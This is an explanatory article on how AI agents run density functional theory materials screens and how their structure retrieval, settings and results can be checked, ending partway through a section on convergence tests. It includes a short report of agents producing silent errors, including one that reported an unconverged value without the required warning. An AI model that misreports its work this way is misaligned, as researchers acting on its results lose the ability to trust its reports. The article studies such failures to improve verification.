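# Verification and human oversight of AI agents in computational materials discovery

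## How AI agents run electronic-structure screens

Computational materials discovery is the search for useful materials by calculation, before anyone makes them in the lab. Its main method is the high-throughput screen, which automatically runs the same calculations on many materials and keeps those that meet set criteria. For most of the past fifteen years, researchers wrote these screens as fixed programs, but since 2025 several groups have handed much of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory, limits and instructions, is called the harness. An agent can take a request in plain words, retrieve crystal structures, run quantum-mechanical calculations and name a promising material within minutes or hours. However, a calculation can finish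 normally and still be wrong, so the agent's choice may not be reliable.

### What the calculations compute

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy and electronic structure of a material. The input is a list of atoms and their positions, which for a crystal means one repeating cell. A DFT program finds the lowest-energy distribution of electrons for that arrangement and returns the total energy and the force on each atom. Moving the atoms along those forces until the forces vanish gives the relaxed structure. The electrons' energy levels give the band gap, which is the energy needed to lift an electron into a conducting state and largely determines what light a solar cell can absorb.

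Density functional theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the quantum part of the interaction between electrons. Duston, Liang and colleagues note in *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) that people have designed most of the available functionals by hand, from physical insight, exact constraints and fits to data. A functional that is accurate for one property may be inaccurate for another. PBE, a common choice for energies, tends to underestimate band gaps, while TB-mBJ predicts them much more accurately.

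The functional is also only one choice among many. A typical DFT result comes from several linked calculations. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists what must be right: the structure, the pseudopotentials (simplified stand-ins for the inner electrons), the sampling grid, the solver settings, the files passed between stages, and the post-processing. An error in any of these can invalidate the result.

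Materials databases store the results of such calculations so that others need not repeat them. An entry usually holds a crystal structure, its computed energy and any other properties someone has calculated. Every entry is the output of a defined computation, as *The Roadmap of Inorganic Computational Materials Databases* (2026) points out, so it carries that computation's approximations. The Materials Project, one of the oldest of these databases, covered more than 200,000 crystalline materials by late 2025, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026). Coverage varies by property, so a material can easily have a stored energy but no trustworthy band gap. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) counted 7.1 million PBE entries for three-dimensional crystals at Materials Project settings in the Alexandria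 database, but only 73,000 TB-mBJ band gaps.

Even with databases, DFT is too slow for some jobs. A machine-learning potential is a model trained on DFT data that estimates energies and forces much faster, so a screen can use it to relax huge numbers of structures and run DFT only on the ones that pass. *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (Nasir, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of silver nanoparticles in which the potential ran three to five orders of magnitude faster than DFT. It also describes a characteristic weakness of many potentials, which is that their estimates are based only on an atom's near surroundings. On a slab of zinc oxide, the top zinc atoms can have the same neighbours whether oxygen or hydrogen terminates the surface, so a strictly local model assigns the same charges in both cases, although the actual charges differ.

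### Energy above the hull

Most screens ask early on whether a compound is stable, and the answer is always a comparison. A compound can have lower energy than its pure elements and still tend to fall apart into other compounds. To test for this, a program plots the formation energy per atom (the energy relative to the pure elements) of every known phase against composition. It then draws the lower boundary, joining the lowest phases with straight lines so that nothing lies beneath. That boundary is the convex hull. The energy above the hull is the vertical distance from a compound down to it:

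Energy above hull = E(candidate) − min Σ xᵢ E(i)

Here E is formation energy per atom. The minimum runs over all mixtures of phases i whose atom fractions xᵢ sum to one and reproduce the candidate's composition. A value of zero means the candidate is predicted to be stable. If the competing phases exclude the candidate, the value can also be negative, which means the candidate lies below the old hull and becomes part of a new one.

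In an invented example, elements A and B have formation energies of 0 by definition, and the one known compound, AB2, has a formation energy of −0.300 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A candidate compound, AB, has a computed formation energy of −0.200 eV/atom. Two units of AB contain four atoms, which can separate into one atom of A and one three-atom unit of AB2. This mixture has an energy of ¼ × 0 + ¾ × (−0.300) = −0.225 eV/atom. AB is therefore well below its elements in energy but 0.025 eV/atom, or 25 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, above the mixture of A and AB2.

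The 25 meV/atom result should count less against AB than its precision suggests. Pires and colleagues estimate that formation energies from standard functionals have a typical error of tens of meV/atom, about the same size as most compounds' stability margins, and note that laboratories have made many compounds that lie above the computed hull. The best current potentials add further error; the one in Pires and colleagues' toolkit averages 13.6 meV/atom on a standard test. The hull also describes absolute zero and zero pressure, as Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams* specifies, so it omits the effect of temperature on stability. Its position depends on which competing compounds are in the database. If AB2 were missing, the hull at AB would be at 0, and AB would appear stable by 200 meV/atom without any program raising an error.

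### A screen from objective to report

Groups have divided the work between model and fixed code in quite different ways. Some of the systems from 2025 and 2026 are:

- DREAMS-DFT, which Wang, Huang and colleagues presented in *DREAMS* (2025), splits a DFT calculation among a planner and specialist agents.
- MASTER, from Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues' *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (2025), has agents choose which material to compute next.
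- Hu, Talit and colleagues (2026), in *TritonDFT*, built agents that weigh accuracy against computing cost when they choose settings.
- Chandrasekhar, Ock and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Catalyst-Agent*, automated the search for catalysts, including the modification of near misses.
- LatticeMind, from Vegh and colleagues, runs fixed checks on the agent's files before the DFT program starts.
- DREAMS-MOF, which Chen, Huang and colleagues presented in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026), screens metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals made of metal nodes joined by organic linkers.
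- Aspuru-Guzik (2026), in *El Agente Potente*, confined the language model to planning and routing in standard workflows and left computation and validation to fixed Python code.
- Yuan and Hautier (2026), in *AgenticMM*, assigned one persistent agent to each material.

(Two unrelated systems carry the name DREAMS; the suffixes keep them apart.)

Pires and colleagues connected Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 5.5, to Alexandria, several property models and a graph of reactions between stable compounds. The *objective* was a single plain-language question asking for a solar-cell semiconductor that was made of abundant, harmless elements, practical to synthesise and new to solar cells. The agent worked unattended and finished in 4 minutes and 20 seconds, after 45 tool calls. It had to decide for itself which numbers in the data would count as abundant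 or practical to synthesise, whereas in a fixed workflow a researcher would have supplied those numbers.

The agent composed a database query to *retrieve structures*. The query kept only stable compounds made of cheap, nontoxic elements, with a nearly direct band gap of 1 to 2 eV and charge carriers that move easily because their effective mass is low. Compounds excluded by any of these limits were not considered later in the run. For the *settings*, the agent chose TB-mBJ gaps over PBE gaps. That was a sound choice, but a query on the PBE column would have returned a list just as easily. An agent that launches new calculations has many more settings to choose, including those that fixed workflows supply as tested defaults.

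This agent launched no DFT jobs because stored results and model predictions covered what it needed. The campaign by Yuan and Hautier is a better example of how agents run such jobs. Five agents running GPT-6.1 Sol studied defects in five semiconductors and registered 540 job attempts with the DFT program VASP over 30.8 hours. Of these, 535 started, 524 completed and 11 failed. The agents prepared inputs, monitored the queue and restarted failed jobs within written rules. The researcher approved the setup in advance, refined the scope and settled questions that the rules left open, so much of the scientific judgement was still human.

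The next step is to decide whether to accept the results. AgenticMM logs a job's completion separately from its scientific validation, because a job can finish without errors and still produce invalid numbers. In the solar run, the decision depended more on chemistry. The agent's first pick, SrSnS2, had a direct gap of 1.6 eV and was stable in air, but its best synthesis released only 6 meV/atom. A fixed filter on stability and gap would have kept the compound, but the agent dropped it because it reasoned that strontium and tin would mix at random at furnace temperatures.

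A *descriptor* is a number that is quick to compute for a material and is used to predict or rank a property that takes more computation. In this run the band gap served as a descriptor for usefulness in a solar cell. The agent's next candidate, Sr2ZnP2, had no TB-mBJ gap in the database, so the agent ran a property model, which predicted 1.63 eV where PBE gave 0.80. The researchers later did the full TB-mBJ calculation and found an indirect gap of 1.50 eV, with the direct gap 0.14 eV higher, so substituting the model's prediction for the missing value worked. A fixed workflow would have specified in advance how to handle a missing value, probably by skipping the material.

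*Ranking* is easier to see in a larger screen. DREAMS-MOF started with 64,071 curated frameworks for capturing carbon dioxide from wet flue gas. Rules about pore size and metals left 6,999, a quick estimate of gas and water affinity left 638, and simulations of a gas mixture left 11. CALF-20, which is already used commercially for carbon capture, failed the second filter because of its affinity for water, and Chen and colleagues kept it only as a benchmark. Their simulations later showed that it loses its carbon dioxide uptake in very humid gas, so the filter reflected a real weakness, but the cutoff alone had still removed a material that works in practice.

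In its *report* to the user, the solar agent recommended Sr2ZnP2 and gave a synthesis plan with proportions, crucible and temperatures. It also warned that chemists had made the compound only once, in 2011, with half of the zinc sites empty, which might change the band gap. When asked for an alternative that survives air and moisture, the agent named Sr2ZrCu2S5, estimated its gap at 1.0 to 1.6 eV and recommended a more accurate calculation before any experiment. Pires and colleagues did that calculation and got 0.98 eV, too small for a solar absorber. The agent's backup compound had a calculated gap of 1.63 eV and was the better candidate.

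Given the original question but fewer tools, the same model arrived at different materials, KCuZrS3 without the reaction graph and Ba3Zr2S7 with only web search. The change in tools very likely explains most of the difference, but with one run of each setup it is hard to say how much was chance. Unlike a fixed workflow, an agent may not follow the same procedure every time it is given the same inputs.

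### Benign, loud and silent errors

Because agents now make so many decisions during a run, it matters which of their mistakes anyone would notice. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful way to classify these mistakes. Its system, Paimon, has one agent that plans the work, others that each operate a single simulation package, and a committee of two further model calls that reviews each subtask. Paimon was tested mainly on molecular dynamics, which follows the motion of atoms in tiny time steps, with a machine-learning potential supplying the forces.

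An agent that sets the wrong time step in a simulation can make a benign, loud or silent error, depending on the value. Suppose the user asks for 2 femtoseconds (fs). If the agent sets 1 fs, the error is benign because the simulation takes longer but the physics is still correct. If it sets 10 fs, the simulation crashes, which is a loud error. If it sets 3 fs, the error is silent because the simulation finishes without an error message and returns plausible data with incorrect thermodynamics.

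In 30 complete runs, each computing how fast lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte, Paimon produced 22 clean results, 4 benign errors, 4 silent errors and no loud ones. A single agent with the same instructions and tools passed 17 times, with 12 silent errors and 1 loud one. Park and colleagues caution that a better single-agent design might do better. Both set-ups used GPT-5, which is now well behind the best models, so these rates are probably out of date. The ratio of silent to loud errors, 16 to 1 across both sets of runs, is more worrying than the rates.

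Some of these errors depend on what the agent tells the user. The instructions required a longer simulation whenever a fit fell below a set quality. In three runs the agent instead reported the unconverged value with a warning, which the human graders called benign. In a fourth it left out the warning, which made the error silent. Other errors come from a single word in a script. In a separate test, Paimon's agent for the simulation program LAMMPS wrote 100 scripts to track lithium motion without its reviewing components. Only one passed, and the other 99 all misused the same analysis option, though LAMMPS accepted every script as valid.

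AI agents can make silent errors in DFT calculations. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026), a set of more than 200 DFT tasks, the model deepseek-v4-pro wrote its own code for fitting elastic constants and got the sign convention for stress wrong, so the constants had the right magnitudes but inverted signs. A stable crystal resists deformation, so a check based on this fact would flag the inverted signs from the output alone. Park and colleagues' claim that only inspecting the script can catch a silent error therefore seems too strong.

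Loud errors, which make a job fail, waste computing time but are easy to notice. Vegh and colleagues cite one conventional DFT campaign in which 14.5% of workflows failed despite automated error handling. With a silent error, the job finishes and the wrong result enters the ranking. If a wrong setting lowers the energy of AB in the example above by 30 meV/atom, AB drops below the hull and joins the shortlist. An error of the same size in the other direction removes AB from consideration, and nobody looks at it again. The shortlist, which people act on, therefore accumulates errors that make materials look more stable than they are.

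Errors also accumulate over long workflows. If each of eight steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about 85% of materials get through all eight without an error. A screen of a thousand materials would then give roughly 150 wrong results, and those that raise no warning look the same as correct ones.

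## Checking the crystal structures that agents retrieve or build

Every result in a screen depends on the input structure file, usually a CIF (crystallographic information file). A DFT program will compute an energy for almost any file, even one that describes the wrong phase or is missing atoms. Most structural mistakes therefore don't raise an error, and an agent has to look for them before it runs any calculations.

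### Why a formula does not fix a structure

Many compounds can crystallise in several arrangements, called polymorphs, which share a formula but differ in energy, density and band gap. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both pure carbon. An agent that searches a database by formula may get a dozen entries and must choose one. The lowest-energy entry is a reasonable default for a stability screen but the wrong choice for some calculations.

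*CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes and debugs its own code for materials tasks. The researchers asked it to calculate the voltage of a lithium cobalt oxide battery, which depends on the energies of LiCoO2 and of the CoO2 left after the lithium is removed. The agent's first script fetched its structures from the Materials Project. The researchers told it to build the CoO2 structure by deleting the lithium from LiCoO2 instead, because the cobalt and oxygen layers stay roughly in place as the battery charges. Either CoO2 structure could have produced a plausible voltage.

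The same arrangement of atoms can have more than one magnetic order. The electron spins on neighbouring metal atoms may all point the same way or alternate, and the two states have different energies. An ordinary structure file does not record which state applies. Rosen, Notestein and Snurr (2021), in *Realizing the Data-Driven, Computational Discovery of Metal-Organic Framework Catalysts*, warn that the choice of spin state can drastically change predicted reaction energies. Finding the lowest-energy state takes a separate calculation for each plausible one, so a screen should save the magnetic state along with the coordinates.

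Disorder causes a different problem. X-ray diffraction averages over time and over a vast number of cells. If an atom sits at one position in half of the cells and at another position in the rest, the file lists both positions with an occupancy of 0.5. A simulation needs one definite arrangement, and somebody has to choose it. For the half-charged battery, Huang and colleagues told CASCADE not to remove half of the lithium at random. It had to build a larger cell, take the five orderings with the lowest electrostatic energy, relax them and pick the most suitable. (The opposite also happens: a compound that a database lists as ordered can come out of the furnace disordered.)

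The same crystal can also appear under several entries. Alexandria includes structures from the Materials Project and other sources, and OQMD, another large database, also includes Materials Project data. Siron, Djafar and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-Bulk*, point out that Alexandria does not make clear where each entry came from. An agent that finds a compound in all three databases might mistake this for independent confirmation when all three entries came from one source.

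### Retrieving the same structure again

Databases also change, and Materials Project's release log, *Database Versions*, contains many examples. The November 2023 release withdrew about 5,000 materials. These temporarily included every ytterbium compound, because the pseudopotential for that element gave incorrect energies. A December 2024 release restored 736 materials that older rules had excluded. The release before it corrected 39,374 materials whose density of states (the distribution of electron energy levels) came from a withdrawn calculation. In October 2026, a release corrected the code that builds phase diagrams from a mixture of functionals. The same query can therefore return a different energy above the hull at a later date, even if the compound's structure has not changed.

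A material's identifier in the Materials Project can change. An entry groups several calculations on one material, each with its own identifier, and one of these also serves as the material's identifier. In the project's forum thread *Change in materials project id's*, a staff member wrote that Li2WS4 had seven calculations and that the one that gives the material its identifier may change. In another thread, *Materials 404 not found error*, a user found some identifiers only in the old database and others only in the new one, because each release had withdrawn different calculations. Since April 2026 the project has also been moving to identifiers made of letters. Silicon's old identifier, mp-149, still works on the website alongside the new mp-ft, but anyone who reads the raw files has to convert the identifiers themselves.

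To make a retrieval repeatable, an agent should save the following:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the material and of the calculation behind each value | The material's identifier can pass to a different calculation |
| Database release, and version of the software that queried it | Some energy corrections happen in the user's software, so an old copy can give old formation energies from a new database |
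| The full query, with every filter and the date | It defines which materials the screen never considered |
| The structure itself: cell, elements, coordinates, occupancies and magnetic state | It remains available if the database withdraws the entry |
| A hash of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents | Any later change to the file gives a different hash |

The hash cannot replace the coordinates, because nobody can rebuild a structure from it. It also cannot identify duplicates, because listing the same atoms in a different order changes it. Recording the release takes almost no effort, because the Materials Project's Python client has an option that logs the release locally and notifies the user when it changes, as documented in *Source code for mp_api.client.mprester*.

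Outdated documentation is another hazard, because agents learn to use databases from code examples on the web. Huang and colleagues' benchmark of 116 tasks included two for which the code examples in the official documentation no longer matched the software. One task was to find the entries in an experimental database that match a given Materials Project identifier. The other was to get a crystal's volume per atom from a local database of finished calculations.

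An example that fails with an error message is a minor problem if the agent can experiment. Across the benchmark, GPT-5 solved 35% of tasks when it wrote code once from memory, 90% with web search and repeated debugging, and 93% with CASCADE's full set of tools. Old code that still runs is more dangerous. The October 2026 release changed the warnings field in the data on atoms' local surroundings from a string to a list of strings. A Python script that searched the string for a word would now check for a list item that exactly equals that word. It would probably find none and treat the entry as clean.

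Materials Project announced other changes in *General Availability of Data Release v2026.04.13* (2026), where it told users to upgrade the client and explained that full downloads now return a new type of object. An agent should read the release notes for the version it is querying before relying on a tutorial example.

### A sequence of checks

Once the agent has a file, it can run a series of checks in seconds, whereas a DFT job takes hours. Fixed code should do most of this checking. In the 44-case benchmark of *LatticeMind*, such checks caught malformed structure or lattice information before any DFT job started. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), a critic agent chooses which of eight checks to run, including checks of symmetry, the structure file and claims in the literature, but code controls which data each check uses. That stops the agent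 from testing the wrong file, though it can still skip a check that it needed. Since the checks take only seconds, it is safer to run them all.

The first thing to check is *composition*. When a user asked CASCADE to describe the structure of SiO2 and gave the identifier mp-856, the agent noticed that mp-856 is SnO2 and asked what the user meant. Comparing the two formulas is enough to catch this kind of mistake. For a MOF, the agent should count the atoms of each element in the whole cell and check that every count is the same multiple of the number in the original paper's formula.

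A chemical formula alone is not enough to identify duplicate structures, so Siron and colleagues compute a fingerprint for each crystal. Their program represents the crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, then repeatedly combines each atom's label with those of its neighbours and compresses the result into a short code. It adds the crystal's symmetry group and formula, and treats entries with the same fingerprint as duplicates. The method made it practical to compare more than 5 million entries, but it can miss duplicates and match entries that differ. Symmetry detection depends on a tolerance, so a slightly distorted copy may get a different fingerprint. The fingerprint also contains no magnetic information, so two magnetic states of one crystal get the same fingerprint. Siron and colleagues had to re-examine 35 pairs that shared a fingerprint although their energies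 differed by more than 5 eV.

*Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) uses the same fingerprint on 14.6 million structures. It matches entries first by identifier and then by fingerprint, never by formula, and it excludes structures with partial occupancies from fingerprint matching. *MC3D* (2025), a database of experimentally known compounds, keeps doubtful pairs because true duplicates usually become recognisable after relaxation. Keeping them seems the better policy for screening, because an unnecessary duplicate wastes only one calculation, whereas merging two distinct phases can remove a candidate, or remove a competing phase from the hull and make another material look stable.

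*Interatomic distances* reveal atoms that overlap. Because the cell repeats, the program must also measure distances across its boundaries. Bonded atoms are never as close as 0.5 ångströms, so a gap that short usually means that the file lists two alternative positions of one atom. Less extreme distances are harder to judge. *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026), a review of errors in MOF structures, notes that rule-based checks wrongly flagged Cu-BTC, one of the best-known MOFs, because its metal sites have an unusual geometry. A failed distance check is therefore a reason to inspect a structure, but not to reject it unless atoms overlap outright.

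*Site occupancy* needs its own check because some programs ignore the occupancy column and place a full atom at every listed position. *LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a dysprosium MOF with the database code PICLAS. The paper's formula has two dysprosium atoms and the cell has eight, so every other count should be four times the formula's. The cell had the expected 92 hydrogen atoms, but 176 carbon atoms instead of 132. The file included both versions of each disordered piece, so the cell contained sixteen linkers instead of twelve and eight solvent molecules instead of four. For the linker, the program found 1,728 ways to pick atoms that matched the right molecule, but only two had a sensible energy. In the rest, atoms collided.

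*Missing hydrogens* are common because X-rays scatter from electrons and hydrogen has only one. Chung and Lah give the example of SEYDUW, an yttrium MOF whose deposited file lacks the hydrogens on two water molecules attached to the metal. Without its hydrogens, each neutral water molecule is counted as an oxide ion with a charge of −2. The two oxides require four extra positive charges, so the yttrium appears to be 7+ instead of 3+. Yttrium cannot lose seven electrons in a compound, so a program that computes oxidation states will flag the error.

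The same bookkeeping, applied to the whole cell, is *charge accounting*. The total charge is the sum, over all kinds of ion, of how many there are times the charge of each, and in a real crystal it must be zero. Suppose an invented MOF has two Zn²⁺ ions in its cell and only neutral linkers:

Total charge = 2 × (+2) + 0 = +4

The cell is therefore missing anions with a combined charge of −4, which could be four nitrates or two sulfates; the charge sum alone is not enough to identify them. The linkers are also worth checking to confirm that they are neutral. A linker with two acid groups has a charge of −2 after losing both acidic hydrogens, so wrongly adding those hydrogens to two such linkers would produce the same +4. DFT programs do not catch the error because, by default, they supply enough electrons to make any cell neutral. The calculation finishes, but the cell contains four electrons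 that would belong to the anions in the real material.

Software that prepares structures can cause these errors as well as find them. Before a simulation, a cleaning program removes leftover solvent from a MOF's pores, but it must keep the loose molecules that are ions. Some programs identify these ions by matching atom counts against a list. A disordered ion has the wrong count, so the program deletes it. In the computation-ready version of DUNXUH, the positively charged imidazolium ions from the original paper are missing, and the zinc appears to be 3+ instead of 2+. The agent should therefore do the charge sum before and after cleaning.

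The last check is a *comparison with the original paper*, which may report the synthesis, the formula and the ions that diffraction could not locate. This takes more time and is not always conclusive. In the nickel MOF BAKGIF, for example, the charges balance if some linkers keep a hydrogen, or if all the linkers lose their hydrogens and the pores contain undetected positive ions. Chung and Lah found that neither the paper nor the deposited file contains enough information to decide between the two. An agent should report such a case as unresolved, since either answer would pass the charge check.

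### Errors among the top candidates

A shortlist can have a much higher error rate than the database it came from, because a screen selects extreme values and defective structures often have them. For example, suppose that in a hypothetical database of 10,000 entries, 100 truly meet the screen's criteria and another 400 (4%) have defects. If 30% of the defective entries pass falsely and nothing else goes wrong, the screen returns 220 hits, of which 120 (55%) are false.

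Suppose a structure check before the screen removes nine in ten of the defective entries and no sound ones. Of the 40 defective entries that remain, 12 pass the screen, so the false share falls to 12 of 112 hits, or about 11%. Checking only the 220 hits would take less work and would also remove the false ones, but it would not recover good materials that failed the screen because their files were wrong.

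Real MOF screens have produced shortlists about as bad as the invented one. Chung and Lah report that White and colleagues re-examined the top candidates from eight recent screens and found that 52% were chemically invalid. White and colleagues used MOSAEC, a program that works out the oxidation state of each metal and flags impossible ones. It agreed with manual inspection for 96% of 14,796 structures, so its errors can explain only a small part of the 52%.

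That figure does not show that screens concentrate errors, because White and colleagues also found violations in 51% of all entries across 14 MOF databases, as Kim and colleagues note. A random sample from those databases would have contained violations about as often as the shortlists did. If the eight screens drew on cleaner databases than average, they did concentrate errors to some extent, but the two percentages alone cannot show whether this happened. A better test is to screen the same materials twice, before and after correction.

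### Repairing entries or excluding them

Kim and colleagues ran such a test with LitMOF, a system of AI agents that repairs MOF structures. A supervisor agent plans the work and passes it to five others:

- The Database Reader collects the formula, cell dimensions and publication details from existing databases.
- The Paper Reader extracts the metal, linkers, solvent and structural formula from the full text of the publication.
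- The Reference Builder turns these into a graph of the atoms and bonds that the smallest repeating unit should contain.
- The Inspector & Editor compares that graph with the structure file and corrects bonds, hydrogens and disorder, in that order.
- The Simulation Runner can then start a DFT job or measure the pores.

The agents run on Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model. Ordinary code handles much of the precise work, such as matching graphs and comparing the energies of alternative arrangements.

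Kim and colleagues compared the original and repaired versions of 4,256 MOFs that LitMOF had repaired and that had pores wide enough for carbon dioxide. They screened both versions for direct air capture, the removal of carbon dioxide from ordinary air. A candidate had to bind carbon dioxide with more than 40 kilojoules per mole and bind it more readily than water. The original structures tended to bind carbon dioxide too strongly, and 97 of them gave infinite values. On binding strength alone, 1,945 original structures passed, compared with 1,446 repaired ones. Both tests together left 192 candidates from the original structures and 282 from the repaired ones, with only 46 in common. Screening the original structures therefore missed 236 candidates and included 146 that the repaired structures did not support.

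If the repairs are right, 76% of the hits from the uncorrected files were false. This is much better evidence than the 52% figure that defects produce false hits, because the materials and method were the same before and after the repairs. The 76% is not an error rate for MOF screens in general, since every structure in the comparison had needed repair. Nobody has measured how the 236 recovered materials perform in this application, and the simulations held each framework rigid and modeled only very dilute gas.

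The reliability of the comparison depends on the repairs. Kim and colleagues checked 1,000 entries of the final database by hand against the publications and found 988 valid. But 200 of the 1,000 had never needed repair, so the more relevant figure is 788 of the 800 repaired entries, or 98.5%. The 12 invalid entries had the right connections between atoms but an implausible geometry, such as hydrogens too close together. Repeating the distance check after a repair should catch most of these errors.

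In another test, LitMOF restored 476 of 500 correct structures that had been deliberately damaged by deleting about 30% of the hydrogens and adding some false ones. Programs from other groups also rated the repaired files higher. For example, among electrically neutral frameworks with hydrogen errors, the share that passed MOSAEC rose from 16% to 80% after repair.

The team could obtain only 36,146 of the 53,306 publications linked to its structures, so many entries had no full text to check against. The version of the database used in the air-capture test also leaves out loose counterions by design. Kim and colleagues count about 20,000 of its 120,419 frameworks as carrying a net charge, and these would fail the charge sum above. The test filtered structures by pore size and cell size but not by charge, so some of the "corrected" structures may still have lacked ions. A separate version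 of the database restores the ions and would be safer for charged frameworks.

The main alternative to repair is exclusion. CoRE MOF DB, a widely used database whose development Chung led, sorts its entries into 17,202 computation-ready structures and 23,635 that are not. It does not force the second group into a computation-ready form. Chung and Lah defend this as the conservative choice, because an automatic correction can introduce a new error that looks more trustworthy than the old one. However, exclusion also leaves out good materials. Of the 236 candidates that appeared only after repair, 175 are absent from CoRE MOF DB, so a screen of that database would have missed them.

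The kind of error matters more than the general policy. LitMOF repaired 93% of hydrogen errors and 92% of bond errors, but only 34% of disorder errors. It could have repaired more disorder errors by replacing disordered linkers with ideal ones, but Kim and colleagues decided against this because the result would be a model rather than an experimental structure.

An agent could reasonably follow the same principle and repair an entry when the paper supports exactly one answer, as with the water molecules in SEYDUW. Where two answers fit, as in BAKGIF, it should set the entry aside and count it in the report. It should also keep the original file next to the repaired one, so that if a material makes the shortlist only in its repaired form, a person can see which atoms the result depends on.

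### Structures that agents build

Structures that programs assemble from building blocks have different faults. They have no disorder and no atoms left undetected by diffraction, so the files look complete, but the chemistry may be impossible. Chung and Lah show a computer-generated MOF in which the three building blocks have the right number of connections for the chosen framework, but their charges do not add up to zero. The generator had checked only the connections. White and colleagues found error rates of 21% and 40% in two well-known collections of such hypothetical MOFs, and above 40% in most of the others. Models trained on these collections can reproduce the errors in new structures. Checking the charges is especially important for these structures because there is no original paper to consult.

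Agents also build structures from written instructions. In MASTER, some agents choose which material to compute next, and three others build its structure. The first writes a script that generates the atomic positions. The second examines the resulting file and three pictures of the structure, then answers eight yes-or-no questions about features such as the number of layers and the orientation of molecules. The third reads the answers and either accepts the structure or sends it back with comments, for up to five rounds.

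Rothfarb and colleagues tested this on single metal atoms placed on a copper surface, half of the time with a carbon monoxide molecule on top. They ran 18 set-ups ten times each, and experts checked the 180 results. Only 47.8% were correct at the first attempt, but another 43.3% were correct at the second and 6.1% at the third, bringing the total to 97.2%.

One run with an osmium atom needed all three attempts. The first structure had two layers of copper instead of the six the user had asked for. The second had six layers, but the carbon monoxide was upside down, with its oxygen facing the osmium. The third was correct. A DFT program would have accepted any of the three and returned a binding energy, and MASTER's other agents would have used that number to choose the next metal.

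The review loop made a large difference, but the task suited it. The first agent had twelve construction tips written for surfaces, and the eight questions covered mistakes that experts already expected. A different type of structure would need its own tips and questions, and the 97.2% may not carry over. Some of the questions do not need a language model. A short program can count the layers from the atoms' heights and check whether carbon or oxygen is nearer to the metal, and it will give the same answer every time.

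## Checking calculation settings before a job runs

Once the structure is sound, the agent writes an input file that specifies how the DFT program should treat it. In VASP, most settings go into a short text file called INCAR. The program stops if it cannot read a line, but it runs any valid instruction, so an unsuitable setting usually causes an error without a warning.

### What each setting does

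The plane-wave cutoff and the k-point mesh control numerical accuracy. Refining them moves the result towards a fixed limit, so an agent can test whether they are fine enough. The other main settings determine which physics the calculation includes, and if that choice is wrong, refining the cutoff and mesh does not correct the error.

Carbon monoxide on platinum is a well-known hard case for the *functional*. Experiments find the molecule directly above a platinum atom, but calculations with common functionals place it in the hollow between three atoms. In calculations by DREAMS-DFT, Wang and colleagues found that the hollow was more stable by 0.104 eV with PBE and by 0.318 eV with LDA, an older and simpler functional. Nothing in either calculation indicated that this site was wrong.

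Many elements have several *pseudopotentials*, which differ in how many electrons the calculation treats explicitly. The program stops if the pseudopotential file is missing, but if the agent picks an unsuitable one, the job still runs and gives a wrong energy, as happened with the ytterbium compounds that the Materials Project withdrew.

Programs such as VASP build each electron's wavefunction from plane waves, and the *plane-wave cutoff* sets the shortest wavelength they include. In atomic units, a wave enters the sum when

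½ |k + G|² ≤ E(cutoff)

Here k is the electron's wave vector and G is any vector of the reciprocal lattice, the set of wave vectors whose waves fit the repeating cell exactly. A low cutoff leaves out fine detail near the nuclei and can distort the relaxed cell. It also usually makes the energy too high, because the program searches a smaller set of wavefunctions for the lowest energy. Doubling the cutoff nearly triples the number of waves, so agents have a reason to keep it low. The program generally runs at a low cutoff without an error or warning.

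The total energy is also an average over all values of k, which the program approximates with a grid called the *k-point mesh*. A coarse mesh can make the energy too high or too low, again without an error message. Metals need finer meshes than insulators because their occupied states end abruptly at a boundary that a coarse mesh resolves badly. Smearing makes that boundary gradual, which helps the calculation converge, but too much smearing changes the energy.

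*Spin and magnetic order* are easy to get wrong. With spin polarisation off, the program treats a magnet as nonmagnetic and usually gives too high an energy. With it on, the result can still depend on the starting magnetic moments, because the program tends to settle into a nearby state. It may finish normally with all spins aligned in a material whose spins should alternate. The output lists the final moments, but the program does not check them.

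PBE spreads the d and f electrons of many metal atoms too widely. The *Hubbard U* is an energy penalty, in eV, that keeps them on their atoms. Without it, a calculation can wrongly predict that an insulating oxide is a metal. The program accepts almost any value for U, and a badly chosen one distorts reaction energies and band gaps.

Finally, weak van der Waals forces hold the sheets of a layered material together, and PBE mostly leaves them out. Without a *van der Waals correction*, the layers move too far apart during relaxation. VASP adds the correction only if it is turned on in the input file, and prints no warning when a calculation on a layered crystal omits it.

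### A convergence test, step by step

The usual way to choose the cutoff and the mesh is a convergence test:

1. Choose the quantity that matters and a tolerance, such as 1 meV/atom in the energy.
2. Run one calculation with very strict settings, as a reference.
3. Keep the mesh fine, raise the cutoff in steps and record each difference from the reference.
4. Take the lowest cutoff from which every higher value also stays within the tolerance.
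5. Do the same for the mesh, with the cutoff held high.
6. Run one calculation with both chosen settings, to check that their errors together are still acceptable.

The fourth step prevents a mesh from being accepted because its error is small by chance. Suppose that meshes of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 points per direction give errors of +9, −0.6, +1.8, −0.4 and +0.2 meV/atom. A search for the first error smaller than 1 meV/atom in magnitude would stop at 6, where the error happens to be crossing zero. The right choice is 10, because the error stays within that limit at 12 as well.

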